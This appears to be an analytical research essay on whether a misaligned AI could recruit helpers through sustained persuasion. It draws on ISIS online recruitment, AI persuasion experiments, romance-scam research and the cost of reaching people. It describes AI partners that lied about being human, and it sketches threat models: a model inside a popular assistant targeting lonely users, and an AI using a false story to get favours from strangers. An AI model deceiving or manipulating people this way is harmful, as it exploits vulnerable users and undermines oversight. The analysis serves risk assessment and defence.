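Berger (2015) describes how ISIS recruited Americans and Europeans online, drawing on about 1,600 Twitter accounts. ISIS supporters looked for people who expressed religious or anti-Western views, and sometimes started a conversation by replying to a post about a pet or a meal. They often posted 50 or 60 times a day, and a few posted more than 250 times on some days, so a prospect could find someone to talk to at any hour. They told prospects not to befriend non-Muslims, mocked Muslims with mainstream views and sometimes discouraged visits to mosques. Conversations that went beyond the first contact usually included at least one person formally aligned with ISIS, and often four or five.

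*Islamic State and the lonely young American* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, shortened from a June 2015 New York Times story) follows a 23-year-old Sunday school teacher in rural Washington State, called Alex in the story. In August 2014 she saw a news alert that ISIS had beheaded the journalist James Foley and went on Twitter to find people who could explain why. ISIS supporters answered politely and asked about her family and her plans. One man chatted with her for hours every day, and from November another, who called himself Faisal, became an almost constant companion. According to MPR News (2015), she and her ISIS contact talked online for as many as seven hours a day. On 28 December, just over four months after she first heard of ISIS, she converted to Islam in a Twitter post.

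When Alex found a mosque five miles from her home, Faisal discouraged her from going. In February he suggested that she come to Austria with her 11-year-old brother to meet a future husband, and offered to buy the tickets. Her grandmother confronted him over Skype in late March. He promised to leave Alex alone, but the two were soon writing to each other again and were still doing so months later.

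The people behind several dozen accounts spent thousands of hours on her over more than six months and sent her money and chocolate. Even 2,000 hours would be a year of full-time work for one person, and she had not travelled by the time of the story. But the total can't be turned into hours per recruit, because some of those hours probably went on public posts that other people also read, and a recruiter waiting for one reply can write to someone else. Journalists are also more likely to write about extreme cases.

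If each prospect had fully occupied three dozen of the roughly 2,000 pro-ISIS accounts that tweeted mainly in English, those accounts could have courted only about 55 people at once, and recruiters' time would have been very scarce. But recruiters with better prospects waiting would probably not have spent so long on a woman who still taught at her church and followed Christian friends. They may have had other reasons for patience, since Western recruits had unusual propaganda value and some supporters may have enjoyed the conversations. Recruiters also had plenty of time. According to a passage from the New York Times story, quoted in Religion & Politics' *ISIS and the Lonely Young American* (2015), ISIS ran a 24-hour online operation, and much larger rings of volunteers and fans extended its reach.

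Alex had gone looking for ISIS supporters, as had Ali Amin, a lonely Virginia teenager. *Online Embrace From ISIS, a Few Clicks Away* (Shane, Apuzzo and Schmitt, 2015) reports that he went online out of curiosity and found a virtual community. More recruiters would have made little difference to whether these two found a recruiter. However, Alex knew nothing about ISIS before August 2014, so the months of attention may have made her receptive. If attention can do that, an AI with more hours to give could increase the number of receptive people.

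Some recruiters also had a personal authority that more time online couldn't have given them. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who joined ISIS in Syria and recruited through Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016. He presented himself as a religious authority, wrote to followers informally and became known as the "Jihadi Celebrity". His influence reportedly helped radicalise people involved in an attack on a Malaysian bar in June 2016. Yeo argues that such personal recruitment takes too much labour to copy widely, but that AI could supply it.

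An AI could write in Wanndy's style to more people than he could. It would have more trouble matching his reputation, which probably came partly from having gone to Syria, unless followers believed an invented biography. Wanndy also ran a Telegram group, so he could reach many followers without courting each one for hours. Yeo finds no evidence so far of an organised effort to radicalise people with chatbots. In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to ISIS after long exchanges with chatbots, but Yeo doesn't consider the chatbots the main source of their beliefs.

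### Fitting the message to the person

Faisal, a recruiter, tailored his messages to Alex and kept in touch with her for months. An AI could do both, and also talk to a huge number of people at once. These three abilities are easy to confuse, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of fitting the message to the person. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and tested three ways of personalising the AI's arguments. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons. In others, they used a model trained on conversations that came with participants' demographic and political details, or added a second model that used those details to pick the most persuasive of several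 possible replies.

Personalisation increased the AI's effect on opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version of it added more than one point. By comparison, participants who discussed an issue with the AI moved 2.9 to 3.6 points further than those who read a 200-word message from it.

An AI with no personal data still reads a participant's objections and answers them, so the 0.43 points measure what background information adds to an ordinary conversation, not the value of all attention to the individual. They suggest that an AI with access to someone's files would argue about politics only slightly better than one without it. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports even less favourable research, in which neither customised messages nor deep conversations with a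 chatbot moderated people's political views more than a single basic argument did.

Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). 900 people debated online against either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and politics. With those facts, GPT-4 had about 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving people towards its side. Without them, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

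But this comparison is with human debaters, whereas Hackenburg and his co-authors compared a personalised AI with the same kind of AI without personal data. One version of GPT-4 clearly beat humans and the other did not clearly beat them, but this doesn't prove that the two versions differ by much. The *Science* result is the better guide to the value of personal data, because it directly compares AI with and without that data in a far larger sample.

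ISIS recruiters fitted the request to the person, which neither experiment did. Someone who would never carry a parcel might gladly translate a document. An AI that knew people well enough to choose a different request for each of them might gain far more than half a point, but this is an inference that neither study tested.

### A week of messages

Evidence on sustained contact comes from research on *romance-baiting*, a fraud in which scammers build an intimate relationship by text over weeks or months, then steer the victim to a fake investment site. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless version run on WhatsApp. The researchers told volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week, but only one was a trained human. The other was software built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan adapted from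 scammers' playbooks, and volunteers were supposed to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day.

The researchers needed extra software to make the AI pass for a person. It delayed replies, split long messages into bursts, added small typos and went offline overnight. It also kept summaries of earlier days to refer back to, and wrote first if a conversation had gone quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI overall, and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

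The result supports the idea that patient attention can win cooperation, but it is very uncertain. The percentages correspond to about ten of 22 people following the AI's suggestion and four following the human's. Another ten people dropped out before the end. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who followed the human's suggestion also followed the AI's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat.

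Gressel and colleagues suggest that the AI did better because it listened attentively and kept trying to engage people. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive". If the researchers are right, the AI's advantage came from the kind of constant availability that dozens of ISIS supporters provided for Alex. Installing an app is a reasonable stand-in for a small favour to an online friend, and therefore for the first task an AI might give an unwitting helper. It is much weaker evidence of whether the same volunteers would have sent money, and almost no evidence of whether they would have moved to a war zone.

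### How long a change of mind lasts

A recruiter who stays in touch can renew an effect that would otherwise fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants in the *Science* study again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained. In the later contest between AI and expert persuaders, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after roughly ten months.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how well persuasion lasted over five weeks. In their first experiment, participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college fees for undocumented immigrants or watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. The AI's effect on a five-point scale fell from 0.36 to 0.21, and the video's from 0.35 to 0.20. Whether the chatbot called itself a human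 or an AI made no measurable difference.

So the effect of a conversation with an AI lasted no better than that of a good video, at least on this topic. None of these experiments tested persuading the same person week after week, so they don't show whether the effects would build up or whether people would get bored.

### The price of a reply

Chen and colleagues estimate that the computing power for each additional short conversation with an AI costs about five cents. They found that getting someone to start the conversation costs far more. They tested two advertisements on Meta's platforms and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money. The last column assumes that the conversations would change the minds of five people in every hundred, as they had after five weeks in the experiments.

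| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

In the first row, computing makes up just over 1% of the cost of a conversation. If computing were free, the cost would fall from $3.68 to $3.63.

Chen and colleagues estimate that traditional video advertising costs $100 per person persuaded, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, while video advertisements would keep only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest figure from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median expert said 14%, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, it would cost several hundred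 dollars per person persuaded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, so their table is better evidence of the cost per conversation than of the cost per person persuaded. They also measured only opinions given in a survey.

Scammers' experience suggests that longer relationships with an AI may not be cheap either. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the trafficked workers whom syndicates force to write to victims still cost less than access to AI models. Weeks of messages take far more computing than a chat of a few minutes, because the model must keep rereading earlier exchanges. Prices have been falling, so this barrier may not last.

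An AI that people already use wouldn't have to pay to reach them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A misaligned model inside a popular assistant could wait for a suitable user to mention money trouble or loneliness, and extra conversations would cost it almost nothing. One running on rented servers would have to find strangers and pay to get them to reply.

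### People who don't reply, and people who already have

In the second advertising test, 8,253 people saw the offer of $1 and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, or about one in 113. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and change about 57,000 minds. They think other advertisers could get a lower response, because people tend to answer universities more readily.

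An AI could keep writing to the people who ignored it. As an invented example, suppose that a receptive person has a 1% chance of answering any one message, and that other people never answer. After 100 messages each, 63% of the receptive people would have answered, and after 300 messages, 95%. The last 200 messages would bring in only half as many people as the first 100, and no number of messages would bring in anyone who wasn't receptive. Those other people would also receive 300 messages each. If they had a 0.1% chance of reporting any one message, about a quarter of them would have made at least one report.

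People's attention is also limited. Alex could talk to her contact for seven hours a day because she worked two days a week and had few friends nearby. If many AI systems competed for people like her, each would get less of their time, and those people would probably learn to distrust attentive strangers. Companion apps might take up much of that time before a recruiter arrived. These predictions are inferred from how people treat spam and advertising, and nobody has studied whether they hold for AI recruiters.

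The same technology can also help protect people from recruitment. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking to an AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. A person's own assistant might notice that a new friend was steering them towards a strange errand, provided the person let it read the messages and the assistant was not itself the recruiter.

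Current filters seem poor at detecting romance scams. Gressel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the others flagged about 2%, but every flag was a false alarm on an innocent remark. The tools check one message at a time, and the early stages of this fraud are almost entirely friendly messages. Software that followed the whole conversation might do better, because quickly growing affection followed by talk of money is a recognisable pattern. An AI asking for small favours would be harder to spot, since friends ask for favours too.

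The AI partners could also lie about what they were. The researchers told three models to play a human, then asked each one directly and repeatedly whether it was an AI, and none admitted it. After the experiment, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it could also mean that the signs were visible to anyone who looked for them. If so, public warnings would reduce the number of people such an AI could deceive.

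Yeo proposes the simpler defence of prohibiting AI agents from contacting people first and making platforms check that a human is behind each account. This would make cold approaches harder if platforms could enforce it. It would not protect people like Alex, who made contact first, or users who open a chatbot every day.

### Which shortage matters more

Scam operations are good evidence that staff time limits how many people a deceiver can reach. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built trust with them. They dropped anyone who replied rarely, kept expressing doubts or seemed to have little money, because each relationship took so much labour. Scam syndicates also traffic thousands of people to do this work, which would make little sense if they were running out of victims. Cheap AI labour would therefore let a deceiver reach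 more people, but the gain would be proportionally smaller than the increase in hours, because the people scammers drop today are the ones least likely to pay.

By contrast, the evidence on ISIS suggests, though less firmly, that receptive people were scarcer than recruiters' time. Volunteers did much of the work for free, and some of the most receptive people came forward on their own. Supporters also spent thousands of hours on one prospect, Alex, which would be harder to explain if time were the main shortage. The best evidence against this reading is how much Alex changed in four months, since there may have been many other lonely people whom nobody had time to court. But her case also shows how much attention the early steps could take, and she had still not made the sacrifice that ISIS wanted.

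An AI that wanted committed recruits would therefore probably gain much less from unlimited hours of conversation than one might expect from the number of extra conversations. It could gain a great deal if it instead used a false story to get small favours from strangers, especially if they were already its users.
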